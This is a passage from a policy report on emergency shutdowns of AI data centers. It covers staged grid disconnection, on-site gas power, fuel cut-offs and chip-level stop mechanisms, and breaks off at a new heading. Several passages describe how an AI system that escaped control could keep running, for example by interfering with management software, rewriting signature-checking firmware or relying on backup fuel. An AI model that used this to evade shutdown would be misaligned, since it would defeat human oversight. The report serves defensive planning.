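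In both events, the load moved to batteries and generators when it disconnected from the grid, so the servers presumably kept working. In 2024, most of them stayed on backup for hours. To the grid operator, a site running on backup looks the same as one that has shut down, so an official who wanted proof of a shutdown would have to check the generators, the cooling or the chips themselves rather than the utility's meter.

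The events are weaker evidence about the largest AI campuses, none of which is in Virginia. The same voltage dips might have stopped many of the GPUs at a site without backup power for them.

### Why a mass shutdown needs stages

The Virginia events also suggest how much sudden load loss a strong grid can absorb. The load that left the grid in July 2024 was larger than Abilene's full capacity of 1,200 megawatts, so a grid as strong as Virginia's could probably cope with one such campus being disconnected without warning, though it would be disruptive. The same loss would affect frequency more in Texas, which has a separate and much smaller grid.

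Disconnecting many campuses at once would be more dangerous. In both events, the frequency rose by only about 0.02 to 0.03 hertz for every 1,000 megawatts lost. Voltage was the bigger problem in 2026 because it made more data centers disconnect. High voltage is mostly local, so a shutdown plan should take particular care with sites that are close together. Sites in different regions could stop at the same time with less risk.

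Suppose an authority ordered ten 1,000-megawatt campuses in one region to stop. If they all opened their breakers at once, the grid would lose more than two and a half times as much load as it did in July 2026. If one campus stopped every ten minutes, each loss would be smaller than the one in July 2024, and the last campus would stop 90 minutes after the first. The ten-minute interval is a rough figure based on the nine minutes PJM needed in 2026. Grid engineers would have to work out the real intervals in advance, and a weaker grid might need smaller steps.

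In a loss of control, 90 minutes might be too long. The authority could immediately disconnect the campus running the dangerous system, accepting the shock to the grid, and stop the other campuses in stages.

Operators also need time to prepare. Meta expects that suddenly losing a whole tent would take down a region of its data centers, because it does not keep enough spare capacity to replace the tent. With warning, the company can move many jobs elsewhere and turn off product features that use a lot of computing power. It practises for such losses by disconnecting or powering off parts of its infrastructure.

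Data centers also have to restart gradually, which makes a mass shutdown slower to reverse. NERC warns that large loads can cause trouble if they all return at once, and it recommends that agreements with large customers set how fast those customers may reconnect.

### New rules on staying connected

Regulators want data centers to stay on the grid during brief disturbances, which is called ride-through. On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write the first mandatory reliability standards for data centers and other "computational loads". NERC must submit them by December 31.

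These first standards will cover the conditions for connecting to the grid and the technical data that grid planners need. They will not set a minimum for ride-through, which PJM expects NERC to add in 2027. Utility Dive reported that NERC also has until March to produce a plan for further standards. A NERC working group published a draft proposal on July 30 that would require large loads to withstand certain voltage dips and resume drawing power afterwards. Regions could set stricter rules. The Texas grid operator has drafted its own, and PJM is considering whether it needs some too.

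PJM has dealt with a similar problem before. Many solar and wind plants used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of the settings on their inverters, the devices that convert their output for the grid. In 2019, PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines for those plants.

Ride-through rules should not prevent a deliberate shutdown. They govern how a site responds to accidental changes in voltage or frequency, and they do not entitle it to power after a utility has deliberately disconnected it. They also would not have to stop an operator from switching off its own computers, although the final text should explicitly exempt emergency shutdowns.

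As a side effect, a site without a UPS might have to add batteries or other storage to ride through voltage dips. Depending on its size, that storage could also keep some of the site's chips running after a disconnection. NERC's draft rules would also help emergency planners by requiring owners and operators to register any computing site of at least 50 megawatts that connects to the grid at 100,000 volts or more. The register would show who runs many of the largest sites, but it would miss smaller ones, such as CoreWeave's 28-megawatt building in Georgia, and would not necessarily identify the companies whose AI systems run at the sites it lists.

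### Turning the power down gradually

Software can reduce a site's power use while leaving the chips on. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this on 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which makes the software. *Nature Energy* later published the trial, according to a company announcement in Latitude Media's *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex*.

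The researchers first labelled each computing job by how much slowdown its users could accept. Some jobs could not slow down at all, while others could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed. The software could then save power by limiting how much individual GPUs drew, pausing a job after saving a checkpoint, or giving a job fewer GPUs.

On each of two days in May 2025, the cluster cut its power by 25%, as required, while demand on the local grid was at its peak. It made the cut over 15 minutes, held it for three hours and returned to normal over another 15 minutes. In a re-enactment of a California power emergency from 2020, it cut its power by 15% and then by another 10%. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs in total, no job slowed down more than its label allowed.

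The trial was tiny compared with a modern AI campus such as Abilene, whose full capacity is about 12,000 times the power of the trial's GPUs. At 400 watts each, those GPUs used about 100 kilowatts at most, so a 25% cut saved roughly 25 kilowatts. The researchers had also measured in advance how each job would respond to less power, and they did not slow the most urgent jobs. A site that mainly answers users in real time might not be able to slow down nearly as much.

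Later tests were faster. In a British trial at a data center of the cloud company Nebius, the cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds and met every one of more than 200 power targets, according to NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam*. Emerald AI's founder, Varun Sivaram, claimed in National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* that the same approach would work at much larger sites. *GridPilot* (2026) describes a system that sends new power limits straight to the GPUs. Over 90 trials, the GPUs' power typically took 97 milliseconds to come close to the new limit.

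An operator could use these methods for the first part of an orderly shutdown, lowering the power over 15 minutes to give the grid time to adjust, then opening the breakers when little load remained. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that training jobs suit this well because checkpoints are natural pause points.

Companies also have a commercial reason to install such controls. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that the US grid could take on up to 100 gigawatts of new data centers if those centers could cut their power use by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. Utilities could offer earlier grid connections to sites that agree to such cuts, and a regulator could ask for a full shutdown function in the same agreement.

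However, none of these trials switched off all the chips, and a dangerous AI system would still be running at 75% power. The Phoenix software also sends its commands to management programs that run alongside the AI jobs. This works well when everyone cooperates, but an AI system that had escaped human control might interfere with those programs. The operator would then need breakers that work without them.

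## How many sites make their own power, and how could one be stopped?

Data centers in the United States have 4.9 gigawatts of their own gas-fired generation in operation, and developers are building another 15.8 gigawatts. These figures come from the market intelligence firm Cleanview, as reported in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The industry calls this kind of generation behind-the-meter because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility meter. A utility can't disconnect a site that gets all its power this way, so shutting it down would mean stopping the computers, the generators or the fuel supply.

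### Why developers build their own plants

A large data center can wait five to seven years for a grid connection, according to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026). *Bypassing the Grid*, by Cleanview's chief executive, Thomas, reports that one Ohio utility refused all new agreements with data centers for more than two years. It also reports that large customers in Texas had asked for about 226 gigawatts of connections by November 2025, almost four times the total at the end of 2024.

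Building a power plant usually costs more than connecting to the grid, but the revenue lost while waiting for a connection is far larger. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the price of an off-grid plant at about $5 billion for a data center with 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 to 12 billion a year per 1,000 megawatts, so about half a year's revenue would cover the plant. Holbrook and colleagues, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think 20 days' revenue would be enough. They count what an AI company could earn by selling access to its models, whereas Thomas's figure is close to what a cloud company charges to rent out the chips. On either estimate, opening the site a year earlier would bring in more than the plant costs.

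Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, note that behind-the-meter projects also do not need approval from the utility or the regional grid operator.

A Texas law from June 2025 lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect loads above 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress. Thomas suggests that this gave some developers another reason to build their own power plants. If he is right, an emergency shutdown authority that covers only grid customers could lead the largest sites to avoid it by generating their own electricity.

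### Four ways to combine the grid and a power plant

Data centers use four main arrangements:

- The grid supplies the site, and backup generators run only when the grid fails. Most data centers work this way.
- The grid and an on-site plant supply the site together, as at OpenAI's campus in Abilene.
- An on-site plant supplies the site until the grid connection is ready. Developers call this bridge power.
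- An on-site plant supplies the site permanently, with no working grid connection. This is an off-grid site.

When a site has both a plant and a grid connection, how much of its power a utility can cut off depends on their sizes. Holbrook and colleagues consider a data center that needs 1,000 megawatts. If it can generate 250 megawatts itself, disconnecting it from the grid would remove at least three quarters of its power. If it can generate 1,200 megawatts, it could keep running at full load, provided the plant can run without the grid. If a site has a large plant and a small grid connection, stopping the plant would leave it with only the power the connection can carry.

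At Abilene, Crusoe finished ten gas turbines totaling 360 megawatts in January 2026, according to Thomas. That is 30% of the campus's full capacity of 1,200 megawatts. Crusoe has planned about 1,000 megawatts of generation there, which could run most of the campus without the grid.

Some data centers are less independent of the grid than they look. A site may draw all its electricity from a neighbouring plant that sells its surplus to the grid. The site never buys grid power, but it is still electrically connected to the grid, and if its chips stopped suddenly, the power they had been using would flow there. A grid-connected site can also open its own breaker and run alone for a while, which engineers call islanding. An official therefore can't tell what would happen if a utility disconnected a site just because the developer calls it "off-grid" or a "microgrid".

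### How much of this capacity is real

Three organisations track these plants, and their totals differ because they count different things. Cleanview counts gas plants at American data centers. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counts proposals worldwide and does not treat its total as a forecast, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). BloombergNEF's figures for plants under construction and in operation are older and come from Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). The nonprofit Global Energy Monitor counts American plants whose main customer is a data center, whether or not they are behind the meter, and Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (2026) reports its count.

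| Tracker | Planned or proposed (gigawatts) | Under construction (gigawatts) | Operating (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, late 2026 | More than 115 | 15.8 | 4.9 |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | 181, including 165 in the US | 7.5 in March | 2 in March |
| Global Energy Monitor, August 2026 | 189, including plants under construction | 16.9 | Not in this count |

Much of the planned capacity may never be built. More than half of the data center projects that Global Energy Monitor follows have not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start year. A permit is also weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560-megawatt plant in Texas got its standard air permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. Developers don't need a tenant, financing or a gas contract to get such a permit. Fermi America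 says on its website that its huge Project Matador in Texas is under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported in June 2026 that satellite images had shown no noticeable work for months.

Historically, about 30% of proposed gas-fired projects in the US have reached commercial operation, according to Thomas in Human Progress. At that rate, only about 35 of Cleanview's 115 gigawatts would start operating. Holbrook and colleagues are more optimistic. They count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for AI sites, although they also describe speculators who order turbines without having a data center to power.

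Operating capacity is still growing fast. In June 2026, Cleanview knew of only four operating sites, with a combined 2 gigawatts. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by October that total had nearly doubled and Anthropic had become one of the largest buyers. Even if most of the announced plants never open, an emergency plan that assumes a utility can always cut the power is already out of date.

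### From Memphis to West Texas

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, made on-site power famous. In June 2024 it began bringing mobile gas generators to its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, and the first GPUs were running by early September. Two years later, Cleanview counted nearly 60 turbines at Colossus 1 and 2, totaling 1.5 gigawatts. Colossus 1 has since connected to the grid and kept its generators as backup, which is the usual path for a bridge project.

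Colossus 2, the largest AI data center now operating, is a few hundred metres inside Tennessee. Its power plant is across the border in Southaven, Mississippi. Tennessee state officials could therefore have authority over the chips but not the generators, and an emergency plan would have to involve both states.

Amazon is backing a gas plant in West Texas that would be larger than any now running in the country. According to CTV News, the developer, Pacifico Energy, plans 35 turbines totaling 7.65 gigawatts. San Antonio Current reported in August that workers had begun clearing land for the data centers. The site would start off-grid, but Amazon says it designed the campus to switch to grid power when a connection becomes available.

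About 30 miles to the west, the oil company Chevron is building a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant for a Microsoft data center. Microsoft has agreed to buy the plant's power for 20 years, according to *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant* (Webb, 2026). Microsoft could switch off its servers and Chevron could cut off their electricity, so an independent company would still control the power supply, although it would not be a utility.

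Smaller sites also make their own power. In Sterling, Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run a data center entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, because the utility could not connect it for many years. Some neighbours live only a few hundred feet away. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, was about to open with more than 500 gas engines and no grid supply.

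### Who regulates private power

No single agency oversees on-site power plants. State environmental agencies issue most of the air permits under federal standards, and developers can often choose which state to build in. A 2025 Ohio law created a 45-day approval process, with no public notice or hearing, for behind-the-meter plants. In other states, the same plant might need separate approvals for its emissions, location and generators.

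A power plant of the usual simple design faces a full federal review, which may add years, if it could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year when running constantly. To avoid that review, some developers promise to run their generators less. At Project Jupiter, an OpenAI and Oracle campus in New Mexico, the developer asked for a limit of 248.9 tons on one of two planned power plants. State officials considered that too close to the threshold to enforce. After about 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. In August 2026, the state's supreme court halted the new permit proceeding.

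Project Jupiter also lacks fuel. Its gas pipeline missed the contractual start date in August, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. Authorities have a lot of influence over such a site before it opens.

They have had less success with plants that are already running. In April 2026, the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI over 27 turbines in Southaven, alleging that they lacked the required air permits. Mississippi had approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines the month before. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit on constitutional grounds, and that a judge rejected the attempt on 19 October. *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, finding that the turbines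 were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. After six and a half months, the court had decided only that the case could continue, so an air permit dispute is much too slow to serve as an emergency stop.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission lines and gas pipelines. In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked FERC to write rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission grid. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), changes at FERC were by January 2026 reshaping the rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. Rules on grid connections would not directly cover a site with no grid connection, but FERC can still affect such a site through its fuel supply. Project Jupiter, for example, needs FERC's approval for its pipeline.

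Texas has one rule that resembles a stop order. State regulators must usually review any arrangement in which a data center takes power directly from a plant that already supplied the grid. In Freestone County, they approved one between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant and a 760-megawatt data center. Under the two arrangements approved by May 2026, the grid operator, ERCOT, can order the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes, and the data center must then use less power or switch to backup. Because the rule is meant to relieve the grid, the chips may keep running on diesel. The rule also doesn't apply to new off-grid plants. Still, it shows that a regulator can write a deadline into its approval of a private power arrangement.

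### Who controls the generators

In an orderly stop at a site with its own power plant, staff would first shut down the servers, as at any other site. The plant's staff would then reduce the generators' output and stop them. Opening the main breakers at full load is quicker, but the turbines or engines suddenly lose their load, and their automatic controls must stop them before they spin too fast.

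The company that runs a data center's servers may not run its power plant. Holbrook and colleagues describe three common arrangements. Some companies build their own plant, as xAI did. Some developers, such as Crusoe, provide the buildings and the power together. At certain Oracle sites, the customer signs separate contracts for the data center and electricity. Specialised power companies have grown out of this market, including VoltaGrid, which runs generators at customers' sites and promises a certain amount of power and uptime.

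These companies could cut the power in an emergency as outside parties, much as a utility could. But a company that has guaranteed uptime may be liable if it does so without a good legal reason, so it would probably want a written order first. Its duties also depend on its contract, while a utility usually has established procedures for disconnecting customers and a control room in contact with the grid operator.

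An order also has to cover the whole plant. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, is due to have 813 small gas generators. Developers like small generators partly because a site can lose one and keep running, so stopping a few would not shut the site down. The order would have to reach whoever controls all the generators, or whoever can open the breakers between the plant and the servers.

### Stopping the fuel

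A gas plant needs a constant supply of fuel. One Texas campus has a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, which Holbrook and colleagues say is enough for about 750 megawatts of engines. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt plant would use about 200 million cubic feet a day. A road tanker of liquefied natural gas carries somewhat less than 1 million cubic feet, so replacing the plant's pipeline would take more than 200 deliveries a day. A large off-grid campus that lost its pipeline could not easily improvise a new supply or hide one.

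The pipeline company might therefore be able to stop a site by cutting off its gas, but gas companies normally reduce deliveries because gas is short. A customer with a firm contract has a right to gas up to a daily maximum, while one with an interruptible contract can be cut off during a shortage. In a severe shortage, curtailment rules generally protect homes and hospitals first. These contracts and rules would not normally let a company cut off one data center while gas is plentiful, so an emergency stop would need the customer's consent or a separate legal order.

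Some sites have no independent pipeline company nearby. In Texas, developers increasingly build their own branch lines, and Crusoe applied on its own to build the one for the Abilene plant. A developer that owns the branch line controls the last stretch of the fuel supply as well as the generators, so an authority would have to approach the company that supplies the branch line.

The chips can keep running after a site's fuel supply is cut off, because gas already in the pipe still feeds the generators. How long this lasts depends on the pipe's length and pressure. Some plants can also burn a second fuel or draw on stored liquefied gas until the tanks run out. Anyone planning to stop a site by cutting off its fuel would need to know about those reserves in advance.

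Batteries add to the delay. Off-grid AI sites need them because a training job's power use rises and falls faster than an engine can follow. At Colossus 1, it swung by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, and the strain can wear out turbine shafts. The gas plant for Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, will produce 350 megawatts, and its batteries will store 678 megawatt-hours, according to Thomas. Fully charged, the batteries could replace the plant for nearly two hours if the site could run on them alone.

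A few sites burn no fuel. Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 megawatts of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. The only ways to stop it are to switch off the servers or disconnect both supplies.

### Whether the plant can start again by itself

A stopped plant can still be a problem if someone unauthorised can restart it. Many generators need outside electricity to start, but some can make a "black start", using only equipment on site. Caterpillar's gas engines can do this in less than ten seconds, according to Thomas, and orders for them at two planned campuses total 6 gigawatts. Turbines based on jet engines take about 5 to 8 minutes to reach full output. At a site with either type, authorised staff would have to lock the generators out and keep them that way.

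Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, but they too stop when the gas runs out. The type that data centers are buying runs at a very high temperature and takes hours to restart from cold. That would help keep a site off, but it would also prolong the outage after a false alarm. Supercapacitors, which store small amounts of electricity for quick release, cover sudden changes in demand and would not keep a site running for long.

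Nuclear power will matter later. Fermi America plans four reactors, though Thomas says they are years away from permits, and Meta has signed agreements for power from existing and future nuclear plants. If a data center drew its power directly from a nuclear plant, there would be little reason to stop the reactor. The plant's operator could disconnect the data center and send the electricity to the grid, or reduce output if the lines could not carry it. Cutting off fuel deliveries would not help in an emergency, since a reactor holds enough fuel for a year or more. Cutting electricity to the whole site would be unsafe because the reactor's cooling pumps need power even after it stops.

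### Comparing the four arrangements

The delays in this table are estimates based on how the equipment works. They start when the order reaches the right person, and they apply only if staff are on site and willing to help.

| Arrangement | Who controls the power | Likely delay | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with backup | Utility; data center operator for the generators | Minutes if the operator acts; up to several days if only the utility does | The site carries on with diesel |
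| Grid plus on-site plant | Utility; owner or operator of the plant | Minutes if both act; no full stop if only one does | The remaining supply keeps some or all of the chips running |
| Temporary on-site power | Plant operator and gas supplier; later also the utility | Minutes if the plant operator acts; possibly hours if only the gas stops | The plant stays after the grid arrives, so the site has two supplies |
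| Fully off-grid | Plant operator and gas supplier | Minutes if the plant operator acts; possibly hours, or longer with stored fuel, if only the gas stops | One company may control both the chips and the plant, and refuse |

### Is an off-grid site easier or harder to stop?

An off-grid site is easier to stop in one respect, because it can shut down at any moment without affecting other electricity customers. Authorities could therefore stop ten campuses at once, rather than in stages, if each had cooperative staff. The sudden loss of load might damage a site's power plant, but the companies involved would bear that cost.

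Stopping a site that makes its own power is harder in another respect, because the authorities can't rely on a utility to do it. A utility is independent of the AI company, has staff on duty at all hours and already knows how to disconnect a customer. At a site like Colossus 2, the same company owns the chips and built the power plant. If that company were unwilling to shut the site down, or had lost control of its own systems, the authorities would have to turn to the gas supplier or send people to the site. Officials may also be less aware of off-grid sites. For example, the register in NERC's draft rules would cover only computing sites that connect to the grid.

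The usual arguments for keeping data centers on the grid concern pollution and other customers' interests, not AI emergencies. Pomerantz, who runs a utility watchdog, argues that off-grid gas plants pollute more than the grid does and that governments should offer data centers faster connections on terms that benefit other customers. BloombergNEF estimates that if developers built every announced gas plant at American data centers, the plants would emit 152 million metric tons more carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035 than the same power from the grid, Newsroom America reported. Pomerantz expects utilities, whose profits are at stake, to oppose the reforms at least as strongly as developers do.

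Developers reply that they cannot wait, and that private plants spare other customers the cost of new lines and power stations. Amazon claims that its West Texas plant "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families". That is plausible for grid costs, but Matthias Fripp of the research group Energy Innovation warned that so much new demand for gas could raise heating and cooking bills, and perhaps electricity prices.

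Many developers of off-grid sites want a grid connection eventually, but BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that their gas plants may keep running after it arrives. Such a site could then have two power supplies, each large enough to run the campus. In an emergency, disconnecting it from the grid would not stop the chips, because a gas plant with a pipeline, unlike diesel generators with a few days' fuel, could carry the load for months.

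## Could the chips themselves be made to stop?

A chip that could stop itself could be shut down whether its electricity came from the grid, a diesel generator or a private gas plant. The proposed methods belong to a wider group of features called hardware-enabled mechanisms, which report on, limit or stop a chip's use. Some are in the chip's circuits and others are in its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Much of the work on these mechanisms concerns smuggling, because the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Only part of that work applies to emergencies.

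Location verification estimates where a chip is. An expiring licence stops a chip after a fixed period unless someone renews it. Remote disabling stops a chip when the chip receives an order. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a protected processor that enforces changeable rules on the AI chip beside it.

All of these mechanisms rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it. In location verification, the chip holds the private key. In the other mechanisms, a company, a regulator or a group of them would hold it and sign messages to the chip.

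| Mechanism | Needs from the chip | Needs from the network | Needs from the key holder | Time until the chip stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A private key of its own and software to sign replies | A fast path to servers at known places | A trusted record of which key belongs to which chip | Does not stop the chip |
| Expiring licence | A tamper-resistant clock or usage counter, and a way to halt the chip | Occasional contact, or someone to carry the licence in | Regular renewals, without fail | Whatever remains of the licence |
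| Remote disabling | Firmware that halts the chip after a signed order | A working connection when the order goes out | Rare orders, and a very well guarded key | Probably seconds after the order arrives |
| FlexHEG | A second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure | Depends on the rule | Agreement on the rules and on who may change them | Depends on the rule |

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

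In ping-based verification, the leading method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server checks the signature, to make sure that the right chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. The signal had to travel both ways, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. The larger figure is safer, because part of the route might be a faster radio link.

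Network delays can make a chip look farther from the server than it is, but never nearer. A valid reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply would show very little, because the chip might be in Shanghai or in Singapore behind a congested network.

Chips already have some of what is needed to verify their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method as using a cryptographic feature of modern GPUs. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

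CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compared the method with inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only ping-based verification and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification. They still warn that location verification has "significant shortcomings" and recommend inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

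Locating chips by how quickly they reply is too imprecise for an emergency shutdown. A 1,500-kilometre circle around the Abilene campus also includes Colossus 2 in Memphis, about 940 kilometres away. Even a reply within 1 millisecond narrows a chip's position only to within 150 kilometres. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also objects that a chip's location is weak evidence of its use, because a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or a training cluster with ties to China. For the same reason, an official would struggle to tell from location which chips were running a dangerous AI system.

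Somebody would also have to act on the result. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside set boundaries. That could stop a smuggled chip, but it wouldn't stop a chip in Abilene that is inside its permitted boundaries.

### Licences that run out

An expiring licence is a short signed message that names one chip and an end date. The chip checks the signature and computes until that date. The operator can download the next licence or bring it into the building on a storage device, so the chip needs no internet connection. This is usually called offline licensing. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists it as one way to enforce limits on exported chips, and proposes letting companies export more chips if the chips meet a new "High Security"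 standard.

The key holder can stop the chips by not renewing their licences, but each chip keeps running until its current licence ends. A chip whose 30-day licence was renewed yesterday can run for another 29 days. In a large group of such chips with evenly spread renewal dates, half would still be running 15 days after renewals stopped.

Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner, but they would also make it more likely that a licence server outage stops them by accident. If licences last 24 hours and chips renew them halfway through, the server could fail for up to 12 hours without stopping any chips. For the same reason, no chip would stop during the first 12 hours after the authorities withheld renewals, and the last would stop after 24 hours.

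If chips had one-hour licences and renewed them every half hour, a campus would stop 30 to 60 minutes after renewals were cut off, which could be fast enough for some emergencies. A campus with 400,000 chips, the most that Abilene was designed to hold, would need about 220 renewals a second. Ordinary servers could handle that load, but chips would start to stop if the servers were down for more than half an hour.

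Staggered licences would at least put little strain on the grid. With 24-hour licences, demand at the 1,200-megawatt Abilene campus would fall by about 100 megawatts an hour during the second half of the day, far more gradually than in the Virginia events. A training run that needs all the chips working together might fail earlier, so demand could fall less smoothly.

### Orders to switch off

Remote disabling would be much faster than waiting for a licence to end. The key holder would sign an order for one chip or many, the order would travel over the network, and the firmware would halt the chips. A second signed order could start them again. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest disconnecting chips as one possible response when someone misuses a commercial AI model.

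A stop order works only if it reaches the chips. If the site's network is down, or an AI system or an unwilling operator controls it, the chips would keep running. Chips with expiring licences would eventually stop if the connection broke, because no renewal could get through. The two methods could be combined, so that an order stops most chips within seconds and the rest stop when their licences run out.

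If an AI system could rewrite the firmware that checks the signatures, it could defeat either mechanism without breaking the cryptography. The check therefore has to be in a part of the chip that software running on the chip cannot change.

### FlexHEG

FlexHEG is an attempt to build that protected part. James Petrie and three colleagues described it in an interim report in August 2024. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip, check what it is doing, and could block work that breaks a rule. A secure enclosure would surround both and could disable the AI chip if someone tried to open it.

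The guarantees are flexible because the rules could be updated. One rule might require a new licence every day, and another might block very large training runs. Two governments that distrusted each other could inspect the design and require signatures from both for any change. They would first have to agree on what counts as a forbidden computation.

Some rules would stop training but leave inference running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a feature that could limit how many AI chips connect to one another. A low limit would prevent a training run on 100,000 chips but do little to stop a finished model that fits in one rack.

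### How ready the mechanisms are

In July 2025, three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, rated the readiness of the technologies a halt would need. Their paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rates a technology "high" if no technological hurdles remain, "medium" if real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" if no working prototypes exist and important aspects remain undefined.

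| Measure | Readiness, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Controls at the data center, such as switches that cut off chips | High |
| Periodic inspections of data centers | High |
| Gathering AI chips in a few registered data centers | Medium |
| Location tracking built into chips | Low |
| Monitoring or limiting use through hardware-enabled mechanisms | Low |
| Checking that new chips contain the required mechanisms | Low |

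The rating for location tracking is now out of date. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports a demonstration of delay-based location verification on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia announced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. The software uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

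Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool that customers can use to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about a quarter of the number that the Abilene site was designed to hold. Its records could help an authority find the company to call in an emergency, but someone would still have to switch the chips off.

Nvidia may be able to do more than it has said publicly. In March 2026, its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman sponsoring a tracking bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in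 writing, and Foster has an interest in tracking being feasible, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable.

None of this progress involves making chips stop. Expiring licences, remote disabling and FlexHEG are much harder to get right than location checks, since a fault in any of them could halt work that customers depend on. The MIRI researchers' "low" rating is still the more cautious assumption for all three.

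### The Chip Security Act

Foster's bill is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. By November, lawmakers were considering it and two other chip security bills for the annual defence bill (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Negotiators were expected to release the final text in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

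The Act would not create an emergency stop. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version proposed in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a regular audit, a statement by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or ping-based verification. The text states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing, or physical changes to hardware for location verification. It also exempts chips in the United States, where the five largest AI data centers are.

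These modest requirements should be cheap to meet. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) estimated that the bill's mandate on private companies would fall below the cost threshold for such mandates. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, complains that the deadlines are too long. The original bill gave the department 180 days for the first requirement. Rehman also points out that owners who knew when an audit was coming could move their chips beforehand.

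One optional provision would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would help emergency planners abroad. The record would not cover the American campuses where a shutdown would stop the most computing.

### Old chips, tampering and stolen keys

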